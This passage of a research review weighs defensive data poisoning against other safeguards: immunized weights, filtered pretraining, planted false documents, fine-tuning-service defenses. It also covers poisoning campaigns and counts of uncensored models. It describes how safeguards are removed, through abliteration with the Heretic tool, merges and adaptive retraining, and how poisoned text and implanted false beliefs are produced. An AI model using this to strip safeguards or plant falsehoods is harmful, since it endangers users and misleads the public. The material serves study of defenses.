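BECON clearly slows harmful fine-tuning, but all three methods end with about the same result. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON delays harmful training without preventing it. This is weak resistance under the 2024 framework, and the delay helps a protector little if the extra training costs an attacker only a few dollars.

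A stronger method of this kind probably can't solve the problem. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built SpecDef, a safeguard that multiplies the curvature by a large factor while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. It resisted ordinary fine-tuning better than any earlier method. After an attempt to retrain it, a Stable Diffusion model protected by SpecDef produced no nude images, while one protected by IMMA produced them for 62 of 205 prompts. But Rosati and colleagues also prove that someone who understands the method can restore normal training speed by enlarging the model. The resources this takes grow in proportion to the enlargement, and only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier, so raising the multiplier from a thousand to a million roughly doubles them. The proof covers a broad class of methods that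 only slow training down. Rosati and colleagues recommend such methods for preventing accidental misuse, but think that security against a determined attacker will need something else.

### Leaving dangerous text out

The alternative is to train a model that never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues screened their pretraining data for biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged 8 to 9 percent of the documents. One version of the filter removed everything flagged, while another used a small classifier to put harmless documents back during the last phase of pretraining. Filtering took less than one percent of the computing power used to train the model, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

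The filtered models withstood long training on dangerous text, and they did not recover the dangerous knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text.

Rosati and colleagues got a less encouraging result with one of the filtered models. In their fastest test, it scored above 60 percent on a multiple-choice biology benchmark after about 126 training steps, while O'Brien and colleagues had reported resistance for up to 10,000 steps. The set-ups differed, and the scoring may account for part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this benchmark, so they removed questions that a model could answer without reading them. A model can learn such tricks much faster than biology. Even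 in Rosati and colleagues' comparison, the filtered model lasted longer than the nine other existing safeguards.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues gave models scientific abstracts along with questions about them, and the filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right documents may not gain much from the model, because they could read the documents themselves. Filtering also does nothing to preserve refusals, since a model doesn't need rare knowledge to write abuse or help with a scam.

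### Teaching the model false facts

O'Brien and colleagues also tried something very close to defensive data poisoning. They expected that teaching a model wrong facts about biological threats would protect it better than teaching it nothing about them. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific papers in two ways. One version contained errors meant to go unnoticed by non-experts. The other changed the text radically and kept returning to school-level cell biology. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the data for the last phase of pretraining.

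The false documents produced no convincing improvement over filtering alone. They seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real material during later fine-tuning, but in many cases the models' scores on the biology test went up.

False documents can't have taught the models accurate answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models became familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better on multiple-choice questions. They also think the documents failed to teach a coherent set of false beliefs because Claude had rewritten each one separately, so two papers might give different wrong values for the same quantity. Anthropic had earlier succeeded in a smaller demonstration with false documents, so the idea may work when the falsehoods agree with one another.

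This experiment is the closest to a direct test of the proposal, and it compares adding false documents with simply leaving the information out. The protector had every advantage, including full control of pretraining and no need to hide anything from the trainer, yet the false documents had no clear benefit over omission. However, the model saw the false documents first, and the attacker then trained it on accurate text, which could correct them. In a poisoned fine-tune, the false text would be part of the attacker's own data and might be the last thing the model learned. The multiple-choice test also can't show whether a model would get every step of a long procedure right.

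### Protection by the company that runs the fine-tuning

A company that sells fine-tuning can intervene during training. Hossain and colleagues note that these interventions require central control of training, so they can't protect weights that anyone can download.

The simplest option is to add protective examples to the customer's data. One such method, Lisa, alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safe answers to dangerous requests. Nguyen and colleagues tested it with three language models and three customer datasets, each one-fifth harmful. Lisa lowered the share of harmful answers in all nine combinations. The largest drop was from 24 to 6 percent, and the smallest was from 41 to 35 percent. The models did about as well as before on the customer's real task.

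The company can also use a backdoor for protection. It adds training examples in which a secret phrase comes before a dangerous request and the model refuses. After training, the company silently puts the phrase before every user prompt, which it can do because it runs the model.

The company can also add temporary parameters, called security vectors, to the model. It trains them beforehand to produce harmful answers and switches them on while the model learns from the customer's data. Harmful examples in that data then have a low loss, so they hardly change the other weights. When training ends, the company removes the security vectors, and with them the ability to give harmful answers. Unlearnable examples rely on the same principle, but security vectors leave the customer's data unchanged, so the customer can't undo the defense by purifying the data.

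These methods suit a mostly honest customer whose data contains some harmful examples.

### How the alternatives compare with poisoned data

| Method | Who it reaches | Effect on harmful fine-tuning | What defeats it | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Trainers who use the altered data | Strong only when nearly all the data is poisoned | Clean data, purification, newer models | Depends on who else uses the data |
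| Immunized weights | Anyone who uses that model | Delays it | More training, or an attacker unlike the simulated one | Often some loss of general ability |
| Filtered pretraining | Anyone who uses that model | Long delay for missing knowledge, none for refusals | Dangerous text in the prompt, or enough training | Less knowledge of the filtered subject |
| False documents in pretraining | Anyone who uses that model | No clear gain over filtering | Accurate text | Possible false answers |
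| Safeguards in a fine-tuning service | All customers of the service | Fewer harmful answers | Using an open-weight model instead | Small in the tests of Lisa |

The clearest advantage of changing the model instead of the data is that it also affects people who write their own training examples or photograph their victim themselves. They can still choose another model, though, and this is easy while other developers release similar ones without protection and copies of an unprotected earlier version stay in circulation.

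Durability is a problem for both approaches because the attacker acts after the defender. Someone who has the immunized weights can keep trying attacks on their own computer until one works. The developer can at least use a better method in the next model, which anyone who wants that model will have to deal with, whereas an artist's old pictures stay useful to imitators.

Poisoning data has the practical advantage of not depending on the developer. An artist can run Glaze without asking anyone, while immunization helps the artist only if a developer agrees to include their style and accepts some damage to the model. Immunization may also make harmless fine-tuning harder.

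The two approaches could also support each other. Filtering can force an attacker to collect far more technical text than anyone can check by hand, so some of the errors a protector had planted in it would probably get through. Poisoned data is therefore likely to work best against people fine-tuning a filtered model, but none of these teams tested that combination.

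## Observations of poisoning and malicious fine-tuning in the world

People have downloaded tools for cloaking and poisoning pictures millions of times, and tens of thousands of harmful fine-tunes are in circulation. Neither figure measures how often poisoned data has made a harmful fine-tune fail. But studies of these fine-tunes give a fair idea of what data their makers use, and therefore of how often that data could include poisoned samples.

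### Downloads of the protective tools

Glaze had five million downloads in the 21 months after its release in March 2023, and the total later rose to almost seven million, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads within five days of its release in January 2024, according to the University of Chicago's *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024). The Nightshade team had to add download links elsewhere to reduce the load on the university's servers.

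The number of users is probably much smaller than the number of downloads, because anyone who installs each new version is counted several times. For comparison, the United States has about 2.67 million working artists, according to ETCentric's *AI Poison Pill App Nightshade Has 250K Downloads in 5 Days* (2024), though the downloads come from all over the world. The totals also don't show how many pictures people cloaked, or whether anyone later trained on them.

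The tools came too late to do much for some artists, because image generators could already imitate their styles. Ben Zhao, whose laboratory makes both tools, gives the example of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, whose name people put into prompts for the generator Midjourney up to 150,000 times a month. Those users need no fine-tuning to imitate his style, so cloaking new paintings would not stop them.

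Zhao also told an audience of artists that poisoning 500 prompts leaves a model able to generate only random pixels. The Nightshade team got similar results in a laboratory experiment, but there the poisoned pictures made up a fifth of the new training data. Download counts can't show whether Nightshade pictures have reached close to that share of a company's training set, or how many the company filtered out.

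### How little evidence comes from outside the laboratory

In their August 2026 survey of protective perturbations, Zhang and colleagues grade methods by the evidence for them. The lowest level is a laboratory test on the developers' own models. The next is a test on something the developers don't control, such as a commercial service or a panel of human raters. The highest is sustained use in practice.

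The survey lists 48 methods for making pictures unlearnable, 15 of which are meant for image generators. Zhang and colleagues grade 11 of these, including Glaze and Nightshade, as "non-adaptive", the lowest grade for resistance to countermeasures. This seems harsh on Glaze, whose makers did test several countermeasures. Only Glaze and MetaCloak have evidence from outside the laboratory.

Tests are tougher for a related group of 34 methods, which protect pictures against editing or imitation by already trained models. Eighteen have been tested against a countermeasure designed to remove the protection. However, this grade means only that someone ran such a test, and the protection may have weakened badly. Three of the 34 have outside evidence beyond human raters. For example, DORMANT, which is meant to stop people from animating someone's photo, was tested by its developers on six commercial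 animation services. None of the 34 has evidence from sustained use.

The survey covers only images, so it provides no evidence about poisoned text. For images, it confirms that there is little evidence of what the tools achieve in use, despite their many downloads.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which began in early January 2026, is a campaign to damage AI models in general. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one of its anonymous members told The Register, a technology news site, that they work for major US AI companies. The member called the project a weapon and dismissed regulation as too late because the technology has already spread around the world. On the project's website, the members write that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence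 systems".

The campaign relies on website owners, who hide links to the project's poisoned text in their pages. Visitors won't see the links, but the programs that collect training data will follow them. Owners can also have their own servers fetch the text and pass it on. Most of the text is computer code with logic errors.

A commenter posted a code sample in *Poison Fountain*, a thread that atomic128 started on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The code is supposed to calculate how large the Earth looks from a satellite. It gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres rather than 6,371, and it subtracts the satellite's altitude from the radius instead of adding it. One of the explanatory notes also has a percent sign in place of a division sign.

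A company could identify and discard this sample just by running the program. For a satellite at 550 kilometres, the program tries to take the arcsine of 7,381/6,831, or about 1.08. The arcsine of a number above 1 doesn't exist, so the program stops with an error message. The wrong radius alone would be harder to catch, because with the addition corrected, the program would run normally and give an angle of 68.5 degrees instead of 67.0.

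Commenters in the thread disagreed about how easily AI companies could filter the text. One pointed out that a language model writes new text for each visitor, so a filter can't look for fixed phrases. Others replied that ordinary statistical checks or a small language model would detect it, and that large developers already test whether new data improves a trial model before they use it. These are the opinions of anonymous programmers, none of whom ran a test.

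Poison Fountain's text is probably easy to get into a training set. SecureLayer7's *training data poisoning*, a security company's guide, cites a 2024 estimate that one person could place tens of thousands of poisoned samples in common training sets for under $100. It is less clear whether the text would affect a model, because Poison Fountain's code has no trigger, unlike the 250 documents in the experiment that UK AISI announced. When Landymore wrote, about a week after the launch, it was also unclear how many sites would join or whether companies could filter the text out.

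Even if Poison Fountain works, it is poorly suited to stopping malicious fine-tuners. It targets web crawlers, the programs that collect text from the whole web, which mostly belong to large companies. Someone who removes a model's refusals needs only a few examples, so they don't need a crawler to collect data.

### Groups that plant falsehoods

A larger group, the Reddit community r/poisonai, posts its falsehoods openly. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members write absurd stories in the style of news or personal experience, hoping that AI systems will repeat them. In one story, President Trump dies on June 7, 2026 of rabies he caught from Vice President Vance, who also dies. For a while, users who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo got AI summaries stating that Trump had died of rabies,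 but the mistake was gone by the time AdNews reported it.

This was almost certainly a failure of search, not training. Dellinger (2026) reports in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that DuckDuckGo builds its AI features on other companies' models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and versions of Claude, Mistral and GPT-5.4. Gpt-oss came out in 2025, so its weights can't contain a story about June 2026. Dellinger's article appeared on June 25, less than three weeks after the supposed death. Any developer would have had to work very fast to collect the posts, train on them and release a new model in that time. The summary probably drew on pages the search engine had just found.

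The rabies story shows that planted text can mislead a system that looks things up, but it isn't evidence that the text would mislead a model trained on it, which is what defensive poisoning is meant to do. A search-based answer depends on a handful of pages, and the effect ends when the search engine drops them. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the rest of the training set can outweigh the planted text.

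False claims about invented subjects are even easier to plant, because nobody has written anything true about them. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) describes a fictional cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath. As late as February 2026, Google's AI Overviews included the claims that the cat wears a top hat, speaks Cantonese and likes sweets. Decoy instructions for a rare procedure would have a similar advantage, because little accurate text about it exists.

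However, moderators would be more likely to remove the decoys. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against r/poisonai because its posts are clearly satire. Reddit's rules prohibit AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, and the company uses language models to look for coordinated fake posts. Its recent improvements have caught about 25,000 of them. The rabies story stays up because no sensible reader would believe it, but convincing false laboratory instructions could not be defended as satire.

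### Image fine-tunes of real people

Image models of real people are the easiest harmful fine-tunes to count. Hawkins and colleagues used public tags and descriptions to count the celebrity models on Civitai, as described earlier. They did not examine the training pictures, so the pictures' origin has to be inferred, though the models' subjects give some idea of it. Among the 100 most downloaded of these models, 46 showed people who work in film or television, 25 showed musicians, 14 showed performers in sexual content, 13 showed internet personalities and two showed mixed groups.

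An actress has little control over pictures of herself. Studios, newspapers and fans publish most of them and have little reason to run a cloaking tool. Years of uncloaked pictures are already available, and a fine-tuner needs only 20 to 200. The chance that poisoned pictures make up most of the training set is therefore close to zero.

Internet personalities publish many of their own pictures, so they could cloak new ones, but they seem to be the subjects of only a small share of celebrity models. Of the 34,439 celebrity models, about 1,165 had an Instagram tag, and at most 2,273, or 7 percent, had a tag for Instagram, TikTok, Twitch or YouTube. The real share may be higher, since uploaders don't always add such tags.

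*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) studies the people depicted on the same site and identifies 8,243 of them, most associated with countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Language models were used to work out who each person was, so the method could find only people with a public record. Several of the site's most popular adapters depict no particular person but add a sexual pose or style, and some of these have more than 150,000 downloads. A user can combine one of them with a model of a victim's face, and cloaking the victim's pictures does not affect that adapter.

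Private victims are mostly missing from these counts, because people who make a model of a classmate or former partner have little reason to publish it. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15 percent of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected to their school, and 13 percent of British teenagers had come across one themselves. The surveys don't show how many of the people responsible fine-tuned a model rather than using a ready-made app on a single photo.

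Cloaking is most likely to protect victims who are not public figures. Most online pictures of a teenager come from the teenager, friends and family, who could in principle cloak all of them. But a classmate can take new, uncloaked pictures, and older ones may already be on other people's phones.

The counts also weaken the argument that poisoning will work because many fine-tuners are beginners who would not know how to purify a picture. Half of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a celebrity model had shared only one, so beginners are common. But one account had uploaded 975 models, and the average model had been downloaded more than 400 times. Most users of these models never train anything, so poison can keep a model from them only by stopping the person who makes it. Someone who has made hundreds of models is much more likely than a beginner to recognise a cloaked picture and know what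 to do about it.

### Language models without safeguards

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) does a similar count for language models. The lab searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. GPT-5 sorted the models and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the figures are approximate.

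10a Labs cites two other studies with totals of the same order of magnitude. Sokhansanj (2025) profiled 8,608 such models and found that they complied with 74 percent of unsafe requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified about 11,000 by using a neural network to find models related to a small set of known examples. The totals probably differ mainly because the studies treat copies differently.

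For defensive poisoning, the most important finding is how producers now remove safeguards. In November 2025 a free tool called Heretic reduced abliteration, the direct editing of weights to remove refusals, to a single typed command. Heretic accounted for more than half of new originals in its first month and again in early 2026:

| | Before Heretic | After Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| New original models per month | 89 | 338 |
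| People or groups producing them | About 640 | Over 1,055 |

The second row is a running total, so some of that growth would have happened anyway. The monthly figure is a better sign of the tool's influence. Heretic does not train the model on harmful answers, so a protector has no such dataset to poison. Another 547 models in the collection are merges, which combine the weights of finished models and also need no new training examples.

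Some producers still use fine-tuning. A common method trains the model on conversations with all the refusals removed. 10a Labs also found 178 datasets on Hugging Face that it classed as malicious. The only plausible way for a protector to reach people who remove safeguards is to post a decoy among such datasets. But fine-tuners can see which datasets earlier successful models used, and training on a decoy full of wrong answers might still remove the model's refusals.

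The other figures suggest this route is even more limited. About 61 percent of producers had published a single model, while 22 of them accounted for 31 percent of all originals. One producer, huihui-ai, had made 192 originals, and other people had made roughly 1,800 copies of them. Hugging Face no longer hosts the account of one major redistributor, Triangle104, but copies of its models persist elsewhere. Poisoning a dataset today can't affect any of these finished models.

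People who want a harmful application often skip training altogether, so they don't need a training dataset. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use a model without safeguards, and classed 411 of them as openly malicious. One developer built two hacking tools, including a malware generator, on an existing model from the Dolphin family. The developer did not train the model further, and the malicious part is in the instructions and software around it.

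These counts don't cover models fine-tuned on hazardous technical knowledge, the case that worries biosecurity researchers most. Whoever made such a model would have strong reasons not to publish it. Poisoned public data could matter more for these models than the figures for deepfakes and refusals suggest. The 10a Labs study also covered only public pages on two sites, leaving out Chinese platforms such as ModelScope and Gitee.

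### Why counting cannot show whether poison works

Every study of fine-tunes in circulation misses failed attempts, because people publish the models that work. Someone whose model gives a celebrity the wrong face will usually delete it and try again, or give up. If 1,000 people try to make a model and poisoned pictures stop 300 of them, an observer will find 700 models, just as if only 700 people had tried and all had succeeded.

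Trends over time can't show whether poisoning has prevented malicious fine-tuning, because other changes are much larger than any likely effect of poisoning. Uploads of models that depict celebrities jumped in August 2024, when a better open-weight image generator, Flux, came out. After Heretic's release, the number of new language models each month nearly quadrupled. If some protection had prevented one in ten of those, the monthly figure would have been about 338 instead of 376, a difference nobody could have detected from the totals.

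Companies are also hard to observe. SecureLayer7, which sells security services, notes that poisoning is hard to trace and that most affected organisations would not announce it. The point is sensible despite the company's commercial interest, because a developer that finds poisoned data can remove it quietly and train again. An outsider cannot distinguish a company that filtered out every Nightshade picture from one that never collected any.

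If a company poisoned its own model's answers to spoil copies, as in the experiments with antidistillation sampling, it could also have good reasons to keep this secret, whether or not it worked. Announcing the measure could deter some copiers, but it would alert others to check their data.

Better evidence would have to include failed attempts at fine-tuning. Researchers could look for them on the forums where fine-tuners ask why a model came out badly, and check whether the pictures involved had been through Glaze or a similar tool. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how much extra data, computing and effort it takes to recover a usable model from protected pictures. Researchers choose the trainer in laboratory tests, but forum posts could show what real fine-tuners do after a first failure and how many give up.

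## Harm to legitimate users

A poisoned file affects everyone who trains on it, so the harm from defensive poisoning depends on who else uses the data. Outsiders rarely see failed fine-tunes, including those of legitimate users.

### Who else needs harmful data

People who build safeguards need harmful examples too. Nguyen and colleagues used BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, to prepare BECON, their immunization method, and to train their simulated attackers. They then counted harmful answers with a moderation model from the BeaverTails project.

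If a protector had filled BeaverTails with useless answers to frustrate people who remove refusals, the examples used to prepare BECON would be less like real harmful behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues warn that BECON may protect less well against harmful behaviour unlike those examples. The simulated attacks would probably also do less damage, making the safeguard look stronger than it is.

The WMDP-Bio Forget set, a collection of biology papers related to biological threats, has similar uses. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on it to see whether dangerous knowledge would return, and used 1,000 of its abstracts to write test questions. Nguyen and colleagues used it for unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose certain knowledge. Training one model on the papers for three more passes then raised its score on a biology test from 26 percent, about what guessing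 gives, to 51 percent. With BECON added, the score stayed at 26 percent. If the papers had contained planted errors, neither score would have shown how well the model could relearn the real material.

Poisoning would do less harm to a filter that only has to recognise a subject, since a paper with a wrong temperature is still clearly about the same procedure.

Biologists and security researchers need accurate versions of the material that defenders would poison. One WMDP-Bio question concerns viruses that carry genes into cells, a standard topic in gene therapy. Examples of vulnerable code can train a model to repair flaws as well as to exploit them.

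Many developers collect such material unintentionally. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, reports that the French and Italian parts of FineWeb-2, a public collection of web text, contain 599 million pages. Nobody can check that many pages for planted errors by reading them.

### The disclosure dilemma

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, argue that people who poison data for good reasons must inform approved users, who might otherwise train on it by accident. But a public warning also reaches malicious users, whose scripts can read the same label a developer's crawler reads and skip the same file.

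Protectors who only want companies to leave their work alone, such as some artists, can openly label it as poisoned. But a protector who wants a harmful fine-tune to fail needs the fine-tuner to use the data, so a label that keeps people from using it defeats the purpose.

An archive could warn that some of its documents are false without identifying them, but then honest readers couldn't rely on any of them. For a subject where one error matters, this would be little better for them than removing the archive.

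*State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) notes that users ignore warnings attached to datasets, and that new datasets made from the old ones often lack the warnings. A warning label on poisoned data could therefore fail to reach an honest developer while still alerting an attacker who checks the original source.

### Keys for approved users

Zhu and colleagues propose a secret watermark. The protector slightly changes some of a picture's colour values, and approved users get a key, ζ (zeta), with one number for each colour value. To check a picture x, these users multiply each colour value by its number in the key and add the results to get the score ζᵀx. The watermark raises this score, so a high score reveals a poisoned picture.

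The number of colour values q that the watermark must cover depends on who adds it:

- If someone else adds it after the poisoning, q must exceed (1/ε) · √(2d · ln(1/ω)).
- If the poisoner designs both together and keeps them on separate colour values, q must exceed (2/ε²) · ln(1/ω).

Here d is the number of colour values in the picture, ε limits the size of the watermark on a scale from 0 to 1, and a poisoned picture scores higher than a clean one with a probability above 1 − 2ω. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, a limit of 8/255 and a probability of 98 percent, the first formula requires about 86,000 of the 786,432 colour values, and the second only about 9,400. Both formulas assume a separate key for each picture, but a single key for a whole dataset requires lengths of the same order.

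In Zhu and colleagues' example, a company publishes dashcam pictures with unlearnable noise. A research lab registers, signs an agreement and receives the key, along with software that checks the pictures and removes the noise. Someone without the key can download the same pictures but can't train a good model on them. The company can change the key every month, but this would not affect copies that someone has already cleaned.

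Peng and Chen (2022), in *Learnability Lock*, tested a perturbation that a key can reverse. Their simpler version changes each colour value x to

x′ = w · x + b

where w is close to 1 and b is close to 0. Each class of pictures has its own w and b for every position, and together these numbers form the key. For example, if x is 0.6, w is 1.01 and b is −0.01, the published value is 0.596. An approved user calculates (0.596 + 0.01)/1.01 and gets 0.6 back.

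On CIFAR-10, a network reached 91.6 percent accuracy when trained on the original images, 12.4 percent on the locked images and 90.7 percent on the unlocked images. Using the key to a different lock left accuracy between 11 and 20 percent, so one leaked key would not unlock every dataset.

But a trainer may not need the key. Adversarial training raised accuracy on locked pictures to 66 percent for the simpler lock and 72 percent for a more complex one. The simpler lock is also weak if a few originals leak, because two original pictures from the same class, together with their locked versions, give two equations for the two unknowns at each position. Rounding would make the solution inexact, but a few more pairs should largely correct for that.

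Watermarked noise is vulnerable too. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, found that unauthorised users can make unlearnable pictures learnable again by using other, unprotected data. An attacker who does this would fail the watermark check but could train anyway. A keyed scheme could therefore block a student who follows the rules while doing little to stop a skilled attacker.

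### Private clean copies

The protector can also keep an unaltered copy. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, describe companies that poison the pictures they publish but train their own models on the originals. Outside researchers could get access to the originals after a background check. *Ungeneralizable Examples* (2024) proposes data that only one authorised network can learn from. This avoids distributing the originals but ties honest users to that network.

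Private copies make more sense for pictures than for dangerous technical text, because the public version of a picture is still worth looking at. If vetted biologists already have the accurate version of a text, the protector could publish nothing, which would spare everyone else the false version. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that companies that keep their model weights private could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users.

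Both arrangements depend on the originals staying private, and a single approved user could end the protection by sharing them. The arrangements also exclude people who can't easily prove they are trustworthy, such as independent researchers or students at small universities.

### Telling people later

A protector might keep the poison secret for a year or two, then publish a list of the false documents. Honest users would have no warning until then, and many would probably never see the list.

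Corrections spread slowly even when official bodies publish them, as retracted research shows. Gracia searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. It contained about 12,200 of them, including nearly half of those on health and biology. In a sample, 79 percent of the retracted papers had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. The exact percentages call for some caution because an AI model did most of the checking and Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools for this kind of measurement. But the dataset is public, so anyone can check whether it contains the retracted papers.

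Withdrawn datasets also stay in use. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), two image datasets of people, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, remained available on file-sharing sites after their makers withdrew them. Within months, researchers had used them hundreds of times in published papers. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends putting a clear notice on the original download page, but people who get a copy elsewhere would not see it.

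Good labels in a prompt can help a model choose the corrected version of a text. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages, mostly from EU laws. Without labels, they chose the corrected one 53 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. When each version had its date and the corrected one was marked as a correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99 percent of the time. The experiment didn't test whether labels in training data have the same effect.

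### Side effects on pictures and models

The measured side effects of altered pictures on viewers are mostly small, according to surveys on Glaze and DiffUE. Peng and Chen's lock worked better with a larger perturbation limit, but they warn that a change that is too large becomes visible.

Immunization can affect everyone who uses the model, including people who never fine-tune it. Nguyen and colleagues compared a language model with a version immunized by BECON:

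| Test | Original model | Immunized model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 59.0% | 55.3% |
| Film reviews, after harmless fine-tuning | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| News stories, after harmless fine-tuning | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| School mathematics, after harmless fine-tuning | 18.2% | 16.0% |

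The losses are modest compared with those from TAR. Still, the immunized model gave about a fifth more wrong answers on school science questions. Immunization may not be the only cause of the lower mathematics score, because a model with only ordinary safety training scored just 12 percent after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems.

Code can be poisoned with little effect on the people who run it. *Train in Vain* (2026) presents FunPoison, which inserts code fragments that run with the program but don't change what it does. In the tests, all the altered programs still compiled and worked correctly, and poisoning 10 percent of the data was enough to make fine-tuning less effective. A developer can therefore use a poisoned program safely, but someone who fine-tunes a model on such programs for a harmless purpose gets the same poor result as an attacker.

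### Medical misinformation

False facts are harder to contain. In a study published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training set, by adding false medical text written by AI. According to NYU Langone, Oermann's hospital, corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical answers.

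Common medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, so a developer could release a model that scores well on them but gives dangerous advice. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review for clinicians, concludes that developers should also check answers against biomedical knowledge bases. Oermann's team built a fact-checker of this kind, which caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content in a simulation.

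The team also showed how someone could hide false articles in a web page's code, where crawlers would collect them but visitors would not see them. This would protect readers, but not the users of a model trained on the page. A malicious fine-tuner could also avoid the false articles by copying only the visible text.

The study simulated a malicious attack, but false text planted for a good purpose would work the same way. It could well harm an honest developer more than the malicious fine-tuner it targets. The developer trains on billions of pages and can't check their claims about a rare disease, while the fine-tuner needs material on only one subject and can choose it carefully.

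The study measured harm in the models' answers, but it doesn't show that any patient followed one. Fears about the wider poisoning movement are based on weaker evidence. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage", but no one has measured such damage from a campaign like Poison Fountain in a released model.

### Wrong answers about dangerous subjects

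Errors that a protector might accept to stop an attacker from making a weapon could still endanger other people. A false instruction could prevent a chemical reaction, or it could cause a fire or a toxic leak in an occupied building. The protector would need expert knowledge to predict the outcome, and testing the altered procedure could itself be dangerous.

The facts that a protector would falsify also matter for safety. A technician may ask a model how to store a chemical, and a doctor may ask how soon after exposure an infection causes symptoms. A protector could falsify only the production steps and leave storage, symptoms and treatment alone, but some facts are relevant to both production and safety. For example, the temperature at which a substance becomes unstable is useful both to someone making it and to a firefighter.

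Users may get no hint that an answer is wrong. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that training on synthetic documents often, though not always, makes a model treat an implanted falsehood as true rather than merely repeat it. When Gracia asked five models 59 questions about passages with corrected errors, a model said it didn't know in only one of the 295 answers. The short prompts encouraged the models to answer, but people often ask questions in the same way.

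None of these studies recorded an injury caused by planted text. The danger is still plausible enough to count against the proposal, because the experiments suggesting that false text could mislead an attacker's model also suggest that it could mislead other people's models.

### Which methods confine the damage

Poisoning harms legitimate users least when people can still use the content normally and few honest trainers need it. Cloaked pictures of one private person meet both conditions. Locked datasets and poisoned code that still works also don't harm people who only view or run the content, but they affect every trainer who lacks permission.

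| Method | Harm measured in tests | Harm feared |
|---|---|---|
| Cloaked pictures of one person or artist | Faint visible changes | Honest models learning the wrong style or face |
| Nightshade | Damage spreading to related concepts | Worse public image generators |
| Locked datasets | Very low accuracy without the key | Small research groups losing access |
| Poisoned code that still works | Less benefit from fine-tuning | Unneeded code spreading to other programs |
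| Immunized models | Lower scores on some ordinary tasks | Harmless fine-tuning failing for untested uses |
| False technical or medical text | More harmful answers from models | Injuries to patients or bystanders |

Disclaimer Injection's harm to legitimate users falls between that of poisoned code and false text, because its damage stayed largely within the fine-tuned task. The original facts remained correct, but users had to read irrelevant warnings.

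False text is the hardest kind of poison to contain, because it can mislead readers and distort search results as well as corrupt models. It is also the kind most likely to work against someone seeking dangerous knowledge.

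## Ethical and legal arguments about sabotaging training

Defensive poisoning deliberately misleads someone and can harm people who did nothing wrong, so it needs a justification even when it works. Its supporters usually justify it as self-defence or protest. Both arguments depend on who the target is. Someone who makes sexual images of a classmate is plainly doing wrong, but a company that trains on public pictures may be acting within the law.

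### Self-defence by people with no other remedy

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum make a detailed case for self-defence in their book on obfuscation, which means adding misleading data to hide the truth about oneself. One of their examples is TrackMeNot, a browser add-on that sends fake search queries so that a search engine can't build an accurate profile of the user.

Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that obfuscation is one of the few options people have left against data collection. Companies know a great deal about people, who know little about what companies collect or do with it. Opting out would mean giving up phones, bank cards and much of ordinary life. Companies profit from the data, so they have little reason to restrain themselves, and legislation is slow. Brunton and Nissenbaum call obfuscation a "weapon of the weak", a term the political scientist James C. Scott used for Malaysian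 peasants' small acts of defiance, such as working slowly. An artist is in a similar position because she has to show her pictures to sell them.

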